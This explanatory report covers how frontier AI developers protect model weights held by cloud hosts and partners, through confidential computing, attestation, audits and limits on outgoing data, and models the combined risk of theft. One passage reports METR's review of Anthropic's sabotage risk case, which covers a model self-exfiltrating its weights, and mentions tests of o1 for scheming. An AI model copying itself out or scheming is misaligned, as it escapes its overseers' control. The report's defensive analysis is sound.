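The announcement didn't establish which weights the Abu Dhabi site would hold. Serving OpenAI's models from there would require a copy of their weights, but the site could also do other computing. The US Commerce Department has required G42 to meet security and reporting conditions in return for permission to buy advanced chips. Those conditions give the United States some leverage over the site, even though the rule that would have covered exports of weights never took effect. But the conditions are on chips, and OpenAI would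 still need its own agreement with the operators on who may copy the weights, who may inspect the machines and what must happen to every copy if the partnership ends.

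## Can encryption and attestation replace trust in the holder?

With confidential computing, a developer could avoid having to trust whoever controls the server. The developer releases the decryption key only after checking an attestation, the hardware's signed statement of which software is running in the server's protected area.

NVIDIA has published a design for running closed models on customers' premises in which "the model provider retains exclusive control of model weights". If that were always true, a developer could drop many of its contract terms. The design protects the weights fairly well from a holder's administrators who have only software access, but much less well from someone who can open the server.

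### From an encrypted file to an answer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a developer could run a model on another company's machines without revealing the weights. Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes much the same sequence for its own chips:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, a system that releases keys only under set rules. It also builds and signs the software that will load the weights. The holder gets a file it can't read, but it can copy the file and keep it in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption years later.
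2. The holder starts the developer's software in a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer within the server. A verifier sends it a random number. The hardware returns a signed statement containing that number and digital fingerprints of the software and firmware, so the holder can't reuse an old statement. The holder can still refuse to start the machine. It can usually read the loading software too, so that software must not contain any secrets.
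3. The verifier compares the statement with the developer's approved values. If they match, the key service encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can open it. The holder passes the messages along but can't read the key, unless it also controls the key service.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the AI chips over an encrypted link. The holder can still measure the machine's power use, timing and data traffic, which sometimes reveal information about a computation. It can also switch the machine off.
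5. The answers leave the protected area. The holder can read them if the user's encryption ends at the holder's gateway. A customer running the model on its own premises receives the answers anyway, and could train an imitation on them.

NVIDIA's on-premises design protects the weights, but the developer doesn't see the prompts or answers. This makes it harder for the developer to spot misuse, although it could presumably build filters into the approved software.

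### Who controls the key and the software?

Encryption does little to stop a holder that controls the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service. The most convenient is the cloud host's own key service, under the developer's account. But the host has physical and network access to that service and could bypass its rules. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also change the rules and decrypt the weights.

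The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine. The host then can't change the rules, but the developer has to secure the service and check attestations correctly, which is difficult engineering. The third option is to run the key service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. Some protected areas have no permanent storage, however, so the service may have to run continuously to avoid losing the key.

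An attestation can show that a machine is running the approved software, but not that the software is safe. A bug in the approved software could let an intruder take the weights from inside the protected area. The developer and the holder therefore both need to inspect the source code. They also need to check that the finished program matches it, because whoever builds the program could add a hidden function. One solution is a reproducible build, in which both companies compile the same code and compare the results.

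When someone finds a flaw, the developer has to remove the flawed version from its approved list. Otherwise a thief could start that version, present a genuine attestation and receive the key.

This system suits a cloud host best, because the developer already supplies the software that runs on the rented machines. It is harder to use with a serving partner that runs its own software. For Bedrock, AWS and Anthropic would have to agree on a shared program, and Anthropic would have to approve each new version before that version could get the key. A licensee that wants to modify the weights needs software with more functions, so the developer would have more to inspect.

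*Confidential Inference Systems* describes a reference design and doesn't establish which of Anthropic's hosts, if any, use it for Claude. The design protects the weights only while the model is answering requests, so an attacker could still steal them from an unprotected backup.

### How much does it slow a model down?

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on a single server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips and Intel processors, first with confidential computing on and then with it off. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. NVIDIA published its own measurements on the newer B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested a single older chip.

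| Source | Hardware | Model | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, software as shipped | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | Two in-house models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 10–13% slower, or 24% in one low-precision run |
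| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% less output |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | Mistral-7B | About 21% longer waits |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27–30% longer waits |

The two MiniMax results are for 32 simultaneous requests, each with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an answer of 2,048. When Asad and Grunseid shortened the answers to 256 tokens on eight chips, the loss rose to about 14 percent. The chips exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt, and with shorter answers, prompt processing makes up a larger share of the total work.

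The protection barely slows calculations, but it does slow communication, including the commands that the main processor sends to the AI chips. On one B200, for example, a small Qwen model took 4.51 milliseconds per step without protection and 6.79 with it. The processor sent about 185 commands per step, and encryption added about 12 microseconds to each, for a total of 2.2 milliseconds, almost the entire difference. Software that bundles the commands can avoid most of this delay. In a synthetic test, bundling all the commands in a step cut the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

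Both sets of figures for the newer chips come from companies with a stake in the technology, but in both, a well-tuned system loses only a few percent. The larger losses on the H100 may partly reflect its software settings, since untuned software also performed badly on the B200.

These results may not apply to the largest models. A server with eight B200s has about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory (about 183 gigabytes each), and some of that is used for the conversations in progress. A model with several terabytes of weights has to run across more than one such server. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure that setup, but they report that the protection blocks the usual fast path between servers, so the data has to take a slower route through the main processors.

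### Which hosts offer it for large models?

NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight linked chips. Corvex, a cloud company, completed a production deployment on B200 systems on March 3, 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*. The deployment encrypts traffic between the chips, which is necessary when a model is spread across several of them.

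Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have confidential computing products, but this doesn't establish that the three companies' largest AI models run on them. NVIDIA and Google announced in 2025 that Gemini would run on customers' premises using confidential computing on Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200. According to NVIDIA, Dell and SpaceXAI also use confidential computing to protect model weights on customers' premises. These deployments may involve smaller systems. The example validation in NVIDIA's on-premises design uses the RTX PRO 6000, not the chips in its large eight-chip servers.

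In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer controls all of the software, as OpenAI does on the servers it rents from CoreWeave. NVIDIA describes the infrastructure owner as outside the trust boundary, meaning that the model's secrecy doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. It still depends on the developer's own administrators.

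A host can keep some control even over a dedicated server. Lambda, another cloud company, lets customers of its bare-metal service check attestations, but it operates the management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware and controls how the server starts. A developer therefore has to assess the controller too, although Lambda's control of it doesn't mean that Lambda can read the weights.

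NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to 72 chips in a single rack, which should leave room for much larger models. NVIDIA claims it runs almost as fast as an unprotected system but gives no measurements on its product page.

### What if the holder opens the server?

In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that defeated some of these protections when the attacker had physical access to the machine. Two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, the third, TEE.fail, works on newer servers and affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect virtual machines on the two companies' processors.

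TEE.fail also showed that its attack breaks attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips, which relies on those protected virtual machines. That could be more serious than losing one machine's secrets, because a key service that accepts a false attestation may release the key to a machine that doesn't protect the weights at all.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside what their products are designed to stop. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, and there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise lists physical attacks among the threats its on-premises design doesn't cover.

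The chip makers' position is reasonable for many customers. A hospital that rents a cloud server mainly wants to keep its records from hackers and other tenants, and it can rely on the cloud company's guards to keep intruders out of the building. A developer worried about the holder itself can't rely on those guards, because they work for the holder or its landlord. The holder can also take a server out of service, claim to be repairing it, and work on it for as long as it likes. The holder is therefore unusually well placed to carry out the attack that the chip makers exclude, which is also the kind that Habryka feared from an executive at one of Anthropic's hosts.

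According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 require the protected area to withstand physical attacks. The vendors say they don't promise this for the affected products. A developer aiming for SL4 at a partner's site would need other physical protections around the server, and someone other than the holder to check them. The EU Code's call for confidential computing "as appropriate" doesn't remove that need.

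The technique also requires the developer to trust the chip maker. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that the system was hard for outsiders to analyze because NVIDIA's technology is proprietary and public specifications are lacking. The chip maker may also check the attestations. The developer Cohere, for example, uses an Intel service to verify the machines behind its encrypted model service, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Intel and NVIDIA probably have less reason than a rival cloud company to steal a model, but a flaw in their products could expose weights at many holders at once.

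### How limits on outgoing data slow a thief

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections also limit how fast data may leave the network. If a model has 1 terabyte of weights and the machines that hold them may send out only 1 megabyte per second, copying the weights takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A developer can set a low limit on the data leaving its servers because text takes up little space. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a server with eight B200s running MiniMax-M2.7 produced about 2,500 tokens per second, or 10 kilobytes per second at roughly four bytes per token. A limit of 1 megabyte per second could therefore carry the answers from about 100 such servers. If the developer limited each server to 10 kilobytes per second, stealing a terabyte through one of them would take more than three years. Real limits have to be looser, because models also send images and files, and servers send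 logs.

The delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. A thief who used the full allowance for 11 days would leave no room for the model's answers, so users would probably complain. A patient thief could take a small share of the allowance each day and hide the theft in normal traffic. A thief could also compress the weights, or send them through several exits if each had its own allowance. The limit therefore has to cover all exits combined, and someone has to investigate unusual traffic.

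A network limit doesn't stop a person at the machine from copying files to a portable drive. At 1 gigabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. If the weights on the disk are encrypted, that person gets a file they can't read, so the two protections work well together. But someone who can defeat the encryption through physical access can also avoid the network limit.

A developer could build the limit into the approved software and use attestation to confirm it was there. But the limit is supposed to catch failures in that software, so it works better on separate network equipment, which the partner usually controls.

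### Which contract duties can technology enforce?

VentureBeat contrasted "contractual trust with cloud providers" with cryptographic checks that customers can run themselves. NVIDIA calls attestation the point where "the business agreement becomes enforceable". That is fair for a clause about approved software, because a holder that loads anything else doesn't get the key. The table shows whether attestation can enforce other duties in the same way, assuming that the developer controls the key service. Most entries are inferred from how the technology works.

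| Duty | What technology can enforce | What still depends on the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved software | The key service refuses to release the key to anything else | Leaving the hardware untampered with |
| Stop using the model when the contract ends | The developer revokes the key, so the model can't start again | Shutting down machines that are already running |
| Delete every copy | The developer destroys the key, which makes encrypted copies unreadable | Not having extracted the key or the weights earlier |
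| Keep the weights at agreed sites | The developer approves only certain chips | Keeping those chips in the agreed building |
| Report incidents | The key service records every request for a key | Reporting break-ins, tampering and missing hardware |
| Vet staff | Nothing | Background checks and supervision |
| Guard the machines | Nothing | Locks, guards, cameras and control of repairs |

A machine that already has the weights in memory can keep running after the developer revokes the key, because attestation, according to NVIDIA, typically happens only once, at startup. The developer can prevent this by requiring repeated checks, as Google does with its connected Gemini servers.

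Destroying the key could be more useful than a deletion certificate because it also covers backups the holder has forgotten. It works best if each holder's copy is encrypted with a different key, so the developer can cut off one holder without affecting the others.

Encryption and attestation can't replace rules about people and buildings. A developer that uses confidential computing still needs contract terms on background checks, permitted locations, who may open a server, who must be present when it is opened, and what happens to parts that leave the building. The visible text of CoreWeave's contracts has no terms on background checks or permitted locations.

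## How is a holder's compliance checked?

Attestation doesn't cover a holder's buildings and staff. To learn about those, a developer has to question the holder, read auditors' reports, hire testers to try to break in, or send its own inspectors. Companies have long used most of these methods to check suppliers. Outsiders seldom know which ones a particular developer uses.

### Seven kinds of evidence

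The table gives the usual arrangements, though a large customer can negotiate others. The last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Evidence | Who chooses the scope | Who sees the result | How old it is | Does it test the protection of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The developer | The developer | As old as the answers, often up to a year | It can ask about weights, but nobody tests the answers |
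| ISO 27001 certificate | The holder | Customers and often the public; the auditor's findings usually stay private | Valid for three years, with yearly checks | No, it covers security management in general |
| SOC 2 Type II report | The holder | Customers, under confidentiality terms | Covers a past period, often six to twelve months | General controls, unless the holder includes the systems with weights |
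| FedRAMP authorization | The holder and the government | Mainly federal agencies | Yearly assessments, with monitoring in between | General controls for federal data |
| Penetration test | Whoever orders it, within limits the holder accepts | The client; others may get a summary | A snapshot, often yearly | Only if the testers may go after the weights |
| On-site audit | Both sides, through the contract | The developer and the holder | A snapshot of the visit | Yes, if the contract opens the right rooms and records |
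| Attestation log | The developer, within what the hardware can measure | Whoever runs the key service | From minutes old to as old as the last restart | Yes, for the software on the machine that decrypts them |

Some of these methods include a check on the auditor. According to the website The State of AI, the accounting firms that write SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, and national accreditation bodies approve the organizations that issue ISO 27001 certificates. FedRAMP's assessors also need accreditation. The company under examination normally chooses and pays the accounting firm, and can hire a different one the next year, so the site slightly overstates the firm's independence when it says the firm has no stake in the result.

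A SOC 2 Type II report covers a period that has already ended, and customers may rely on it until the next one arrives. Companies often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" in which their own managers state that nothing important has changed, so for those months the customer relies on the holder's word.

People who aren't customers see much less. OpenAI's *Security Measures* offers customers "summary details" of its yearly penetration tests and outside audits on request. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page requires readers to accept Microsoft's confidentiality terms before they can get the SOC 2 report for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. AWS and Google also issue public SOC 3 reports. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* page explains that its SOC 3 report has the same scope as the related SOC 2 report. A SOC 3 report shows that the host passed but leaves out the auditor's detailed tests and results.

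### How a SOC 2 report can leave out the host

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm judges whether a company's controls are good enough to meet its commitments to customers. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period.

Most companies depend on suppliers for some of their controls. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a guide by an accounting firm, describes two ways an audit can handle these controls. Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the supplier's controls too. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves the supplier out, and the company describes what the supplier does and which types of controls the supplier should have. The audited company's management chooses the method, according to AICPA (2022), the US accountants' institute that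 sets the rules. The inclusive method needs the supplier's cooperation, which a large cloud company has little reason to give to each of its customers.

METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published an audit report with a carve-out. The *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers METR's platform for running tests, which AWS hosts. The auditor, Insight Assurance, wrote that its examination "did not include the services provided by the subservice organization", meaning AWS. It found METR's controls well designed, provided that they operated effectively and that AWS applied the controls METR expected of it, but the auditor tested neither condition.

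METR also excluded developer sandboxes and non-production accounts from the examination. The opinion describes the platform as it was on August 1, 2025, but the auditor signed it on December 16, four and a half months later. None of this is unusual or improper, and METR disclosed more than most companies do. Its platform sends requests to AI companies' models through a proxy, so a weakness in the platform would not necessarily expose any weights.

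A host's audit report also excludes the controls that the host expects its customers to supply, which auditors call complementary user entity controls. This division follows the shared-responsibility model. According to AWS's *Risk and Compliance*, AWS is responsible for everything from the physical security of its facilities up to the host operating system and the virtualization layer (the software that divides one server among several customers). AWS has published a guide to help customers implement their share of the controls.

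The carve-out can still work if someone compares the two companies' reports, but it fails if each company only files the other's. SANS Institute's *SOC 2 & AWS Shared Responsibility* notes that a company hosted on AWS states in its own report that it will review AWS's reports. METR reviews AWS's reports and does a risk analysis of AWS at least once a year. A reader can then compare the controls METR assumes with the ones AWS's auditor tested.

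A second reason a developer's SOC 2 report may reveal little about weights is that the auditor starts from the company's commitments to customers, which mostly concern customers' data. Anthropic presents its SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as evidence that it protects "our users' information". Its *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, which describes the service for a Texas cloud security program, mentions the company's SOC 2 assessment and the separation of one customer's data from another's. A thief could copy Claude's weights without touching any customer's data, and Anthropic might not have broken any commitment to its users.

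The host's audit report comes closer to covering the weights, because they count as customer data there. An audit of how the host protects customer data includes the weights in principle, even if the auditor doesn't know they are there.

The AICPA also has an examination of a company's whole cybersecurity risk management program. The description for that examination must address every control in the program, including those a third party performs, so the company can't leave out the controls its host performs. A developer could commission this examination and define its program to include every copy of the weights, but it would still need its hosts to supply the evidence.

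### Two clean reports and an untested machine

Suppose a developer rents bare-metal servers from a cloud host and opens a new cluster there in March. The servers in that cluster decrypt the weights and run the model. During the move, an engineer creates an administrator account that several people share, and nobody removes it afterward.

The developer has a clean SOC 2 Type II report for the year that ended in December, and sends it when the host's sales team asks about security. The auditor tested the website, the customer database and the system that receives customers' requests. The report doesn't cover the cluster, which didn't exist yet, and the developer had in any case carved out "hosting services".

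The host also has a clean audit report. Its auditor visited a sample of data centers, checked who had entered, and tested how the host grants and removes its own employees' access. Under the report, the customer is responsible for accounts and software on bare-metal servers. If the host leases the building, the report may also exclude the landlord, whose guards control the front door.

An intruder steals the password to the forgotten account, logs in to a server and copies the weights from memory. Both audit reports remain accurate, because the developer's auditor never examined the cluster and the host's auditor had no reason to look at a customer's account. If the developer's security team assumed that the audits covered the cluster, it may not have tested the server either.

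The server was running the software the developer had approved, so an attestation log might not have helped unless the account had changed something that the hardware measures. A penetration test would have been much more likely to find the account, provided the testers were told to target the weights and allowed onto the new machines.

Better audit planning could also have exposed the gap. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells auditors to obtain a developer's SOC 2 and ISO reports and confirm that they cover the training environments and deployment infrastructure. It also calls for independent audits at least once a year that cover any material changes. An auditor who followed this advice would ask why the new cluster was missing. The guidelines also call for checking that weights are digitally signed before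 deployment, which protects against tampering but not theft.

For weights, a developer could go further by taking its list of copies and recording, for each machine on it, who last tested the building, hardware, operating system and accounts, and when. A missing test would be easier to spot in that record than in two long reports.

### Why hosts prefer to share one report

AWS pays for one set of audits and shares the results with all its customers. According to AWS, customers can download its SOC 2 report from a self-service portal called AWS Artifact, and AWS's *SOC FAQs* describes the SOC 3 report as the public version. Under AWS's standard data processing terms, a customer with a legal right to audit how AWS handles personal data agrees to exercise it by instructing AWS to carry out its usual outside audit. Those terms don't govern model weights as such, and a developer that spends billions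 of dollars may have negotiated better ones, but they are AWS's default.

The host has some good reasons to offer a shared audit report instead of letting each customer inspect. If thousands of customers each sent a team, its staff would spend much of their time escorting visitors past other customers' machines. Every visitor is also a possible thief or source of leaks. Hurel and colleagues list related risks from outside evaluators who test models, including stolen login details, access that lasts after the work has ended, and theft of the model itself. Some of those risks also apply to an inspector who gets an account on a host's systems. But the host also gains commercially from a shared report, because it chooses what the auditor examines and no single customer can insist on a harder test.

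Several developers could instead audit a host together, as European banks already do with cloud companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks' contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. Under the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing, banks may pool their audits, and for critical work they should not keep relying only on certificates and shared reports. Some banks and insurers have formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which audits large cloud companies on its members' behalf.

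Developers could get much the same benefits from pooling. Together they could afford specialists in the theft of weights, and the host would only have to prepare once. The host would also find it harder to refuse a group that included Anthropic and OpenAI than either company alone. However, developers lack the legal backing that the banks have.

Customers can share evidence of a holder's compliance only if they use the same hardware and software. In *Vendor Security Assessment*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns buyers of network equipment that they can't share the work of assessing a vendor that makes a different version for each operator. It advises that outside evidence is useful if it concerns the same hardware and code and the customer can check it again. AI developers often rent clusters built to their own designs and install their own software, so a pooled audit of OpenAI's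 machines would establish little about the accounts on Anthropic's.

Developers also compete with each other, and some compete with the host. They would have to agree on a standard, which might be only as strict as the least demanding member would accept. An auditor's list of a host's weaknesses would be very useful to a thief, and pooling audits would give more people access to it. Anything the auditor missed would also affect every member.

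These objections are weaker for the parts of a host's security that all its customers share. A host may vet technicians, guard its buildings and dispose of broken disks in much the same way whichever developer's weights it holds. A pooled audit of these practices would reduce the number of inspections, and each developer could still test the machines that hold its own weights.

### What have outside reviewers examined?

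Outside reviewers have publicly examined developers' claims about their models in far more detail than the security of partners' copies. The best-known reviews of Anthropic's reports come from METR. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions.

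METR reviewed eight ways the model might do harm, including "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its weights out and runs without permission. METR agreed that self-exfiltration contributed little to the expected risk of a catastrophe. It also mostly agreed with Anthropic's claim that protections against human insiders, including limits on access to weights, would restrain Claude. But it pointed out that Claude presumably has more places to look for a weakness than any single employee does.

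The claims METR rated do not include the security of any cloud host, serving partner or licensee. This omission is reasonable because the review was about sabotage by a misaligned model, not theft by people. METR's review of Anthropic's earlier pilot report was also about sabotage. METR's agreement that sabotage risk is low is therefore not evidence that partners' copies of the weights are safe from theft.

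METR's work shows what a reviewer gains from being able to ask questions. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. Readers of the public report would not have known about these problems. METR also judged all five redactions reasonable, which no outsider could have done. But Anthropic could veto publication of the review, which was a serious weakness in the arrangement. It didn't use the veto, and METR reworded only one minor passage at its request. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

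Someone reviewing a host's weight security would need similar access from both the developer and the host, and either might want a veto. The reviewer would also face confidentiality terms that the developer can't waive. The METR audit report, for example, restricts its intended readers to groups such as customers, business partners and informed regulators. If a host's report has the same restriction, a developer may need permission before showing it to an outside reviewer.

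OpenAI's outside testing has a similar focus on model behavior. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* cites METR's tests of how well the o1 model worked on its own and Apollo Research's tests of whether the model schemed against its users or developers. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers its products, according to the company's *Trust Portal*, but this doesn't establish whether the auditor looked at the weights on Microsoft's or CoreWeave's machines.

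No published security review appears to have tested how a third-party host protects closed weights, though confidential ones may exist. Anthropic requires its partners to run penetration tests, and OpenAI may run its own against CoreWeave, but neither company has published results from a host.

### Do the new audit duties reach a host?

Appendix 4.5 of the EU Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to obtain assurance that their protections meet the Security Goal they have set (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial web edition). The listed methods include frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) to test network and physical access, rewards for outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems, and "periodic personnel integrity testing", which could mean offering an employee a staged bribe. Developers must also run intrusion detection on all networks and devices and have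 a security team respond to the alerts.

The list also includes regular reviews by outsiders, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate" and only as appropriate to reduce systemic risk. A large developer with a skilled security team could conclude that it never needs one. This exception makes more sense for the developer's own offices than for a partner's data center, because Anthropic's security engineers, for example, can't test machines in Bedrock that they can't access, however skilled they are.

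Appendix 4.5 applies to the developer. It affects a host only indirectly, and only if the developer's duty covers copies on other companies' systems. The Code is unclear on whether it does. If it does, the developer needs the host's permission to stage a break-in or test the host's staff, because the appendix gives it no right to enter another company's building. Otherwise, the host must run these tests itself and share the results. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, works toward a coherent application of the Code, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The signatories include both hosts and developers, so they could use the taskforce to agree on an interpretation and a common rule for inspecting hosts.

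Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028 under SB 315. These audits cover a host only to the extent that the developer's own promises do, so a developer could get an easier audit by making vaguer promises about its partners.

California's auditor registry can help a developer find an auditor and make a bad one easier to identify, but it doesn't give the auditor access to a host's data center.

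In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers do this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could be well placed to ask for a list of every copy of the weights and each partner's latest test results. But the pledges cover the developers' own companies, so the evaluator would still need a host's permission to inspect its machines.

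Later that month, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest holders of other developers' weights, didn't sign it. Google and xAI both supply Anthropic with computing power, but an auditor could examine how each company controls its own models without checking how it protects Claude.

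A government could go further than any of these arrangements. The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues outline for the United States would combine in-person inspections with penetration tests by an independent government team, and would protect whistleblowers. Congress would have to create this regime, which as outlined would apply to the developers of high-risk models. Inspectors would therefore also need explicit authority over data center hosts to enter a rented facility without the owner's consent.

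## Are shared weights only as secure as their weakest authorized holder?

A developer with excellent security can still lose its weights through a partner, because a thief needs only one copy. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* opens with the claim that a company's weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". The common saying that a system is exactly as secure as its weakest link is a stronger claim. Applied to weights, it would mean that the risk of theft depends only on the weakest authorized holder and that the others add none.

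Both versions assume that every holder has a usable copy of the same model, that a thief can target any holder, and that losing one copy is as bad as losing them all. The last assumption is right, because a thief needs only one copy. But holders often have different models, and few thieves can reach every holder.

### The cheapest copy and the combined risk

A thief who wants a particular model and can compare its holders will target the one that is cheapest to rob. Suppose stealing the weights would cost $20 million from the developer, $10 million from any of three cloud hosts, and $500,000 from a customer that runs the model on its own premises. The thief can then get the weights for $500,000. Doubling the cost of robbing the developer wouldn't change that figure, but making the customer ten times as expensive to rob would raise it to $5 million. Once robbing the customer costs more than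 $10 million, further improvements there don't make the weights more expensive to steal, because the thief can rob a cloud host instead.

RAND's security levels combine in the same way. A criminal group with the SL3 budget of up to $1 million could afford to steal the customer's copy but none of the others. If the developer called these weights SL4, the label would be accurate for some copies but not for the customer's, which matters most because it is the easiest to steal.

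Many losses involve no comparison between holders. An employee leaks a file, or a criminal group happens on an unpatched server. Each holder then has its own chance, p, of losing the weights in a given year. If these chances are independent, the weights stay safe only if every holder keeps its copy safe, and the chance of at least one loss is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the yearly chance is 1 percent for the developer, 2 percent for each of the three hosts and 10 percent for the customer. These figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones. The combined chance is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98³ × 0.90), or 16.1 percent.

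| Arrangement | Chance of losing the weights in a year |
|---|---|
| Developer, three hosts and the customer | 16.1% |
| The same, but the developer's own risk falls to zero | 15.3% |
| The same, but the customer's risk falls to 2% | 8.7% |
| Developer and three hosts, with no on-premises customer | 6.8% |
| Developer alone | 1.0% |

The total is well above the customer's own 10 percent, so "only as secure as the weakest holder" is too optimistic here. Habryka's "at most" is safer because it allows the total risk to exceed any single holder's. Over five years at the same rates, the chance of at least one loss rises to 58.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the developer alone.

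Improving the customer's security can lower the total risk the most, mainly because the customer has the most risk to remove. Removing one percentage point of risk has a similar effect at any holder, lowering the total by 0.93 points at the customer and 0.85 at the developer. But the developer has only one point left to remove, and the last point is probably the most expensive. The customer may be able to remove several points with ordinary measures such as better logging and fewer administrator accounts.

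The risk depends on the number of holders as well as how secure each one is. Twenty holders with a risk of 1 percent each have a combined risk of 18.2 percent, which is worse than the arrangement with one careless customer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defined the security levels, recommended keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Selling a model in more regions and to more on-premises customers works against both recommendations.

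The chances may not be independent. The total would be 10 percent if the other holders lost the weights only in years when the customer did, and 17 percent, the sum of the separate risks, if no two losses ever fell in the same year. A developer who doesn't know how the risks are related can say only that the total is between 10 and 17 percent. A flaw in software that all the holders use would make their losses coincide and move the total toward 10 percent, but it would also raise each holder's own risk. A thief who stops after the first success moves the total toward 17 percent.

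The 8.7 percent in the table is based on the assumption that thieves who give up on the customer don't try a host instead. Some would, which would raise the hosts' risk above 2 percent.

*The Weakest Link Fallacy* disputes the comparison to a chain. It argues that engineers build well-designed secure systems with spare strength, as they do planes and bridges, so that one failure isn't fatal. This describes security inside one organization well. If a thief has to get past three independent layers, each of which fails 10 percent of the time, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1 percent. But separate holders don't form layers, because a thief who defeats the customer's defenses gets the weights without having to get past the developer's. Extra layers at one holder lower that holder's p, but the holders' risks still combine as before.

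### When the weakest holder matters less

A holder with an older or smaller model, such as the Flash model on Google's connected servers, can lose only that model. If the customer in the example had a smaller model, the yearly risk to the developer's best weights would be 6.8 percent instead of 16.1 percent, no matter how careless the customer was. A developer therefore needs a separate calculation for each model, covering only the organizations that hold it.

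The claim is also weaker when the hardware decrypts a holder's copy only for approved software, though this protects the weights less against a holder that can open the server.

The weakest holder may be the developer itself. A young company that rents machines from a large cloud provider may have worse guards, fewer security staff and less experience of state-backed attackers than its host. A Top Secret government site may be better protected than either. In those cases, the developer's security limits the security of the whole arrangement, and improving it is the best use of money. The stronger partner's copy still adds some risk of its own and doesn't make the developer's copy any safer.

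The weakest holder can also be a different organization for each kind of thief, because thieves weigh the value of the weights against the difficulty and expense of stealing them and the punishment they risk. An executive at a cloud host may have easy access to the machines but also has much to lose. A foreign intelligence service has worse access but little to fear from a US court. Its best target may be a copy in a data center in its own country, while a disgruntled technician's is the copy in the rack they repair.

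Deterrence depends on the thief expecting someone to notice the theft. A thief who plans to use the copy privately may see little risk. Publishing or selling it is riskier, especially if the developer has marked each holder's copy differently.

Finally, some of a developer's most valuable assets may never reach a partner. Models in training, experimental versions and the techniques for building the next model can all stay on the developer's own systems, or on machines it rents for that purpose. These assets get the full benefit of better security there, even if a customer's site is breached.

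### Why might a holder spend too little on security?

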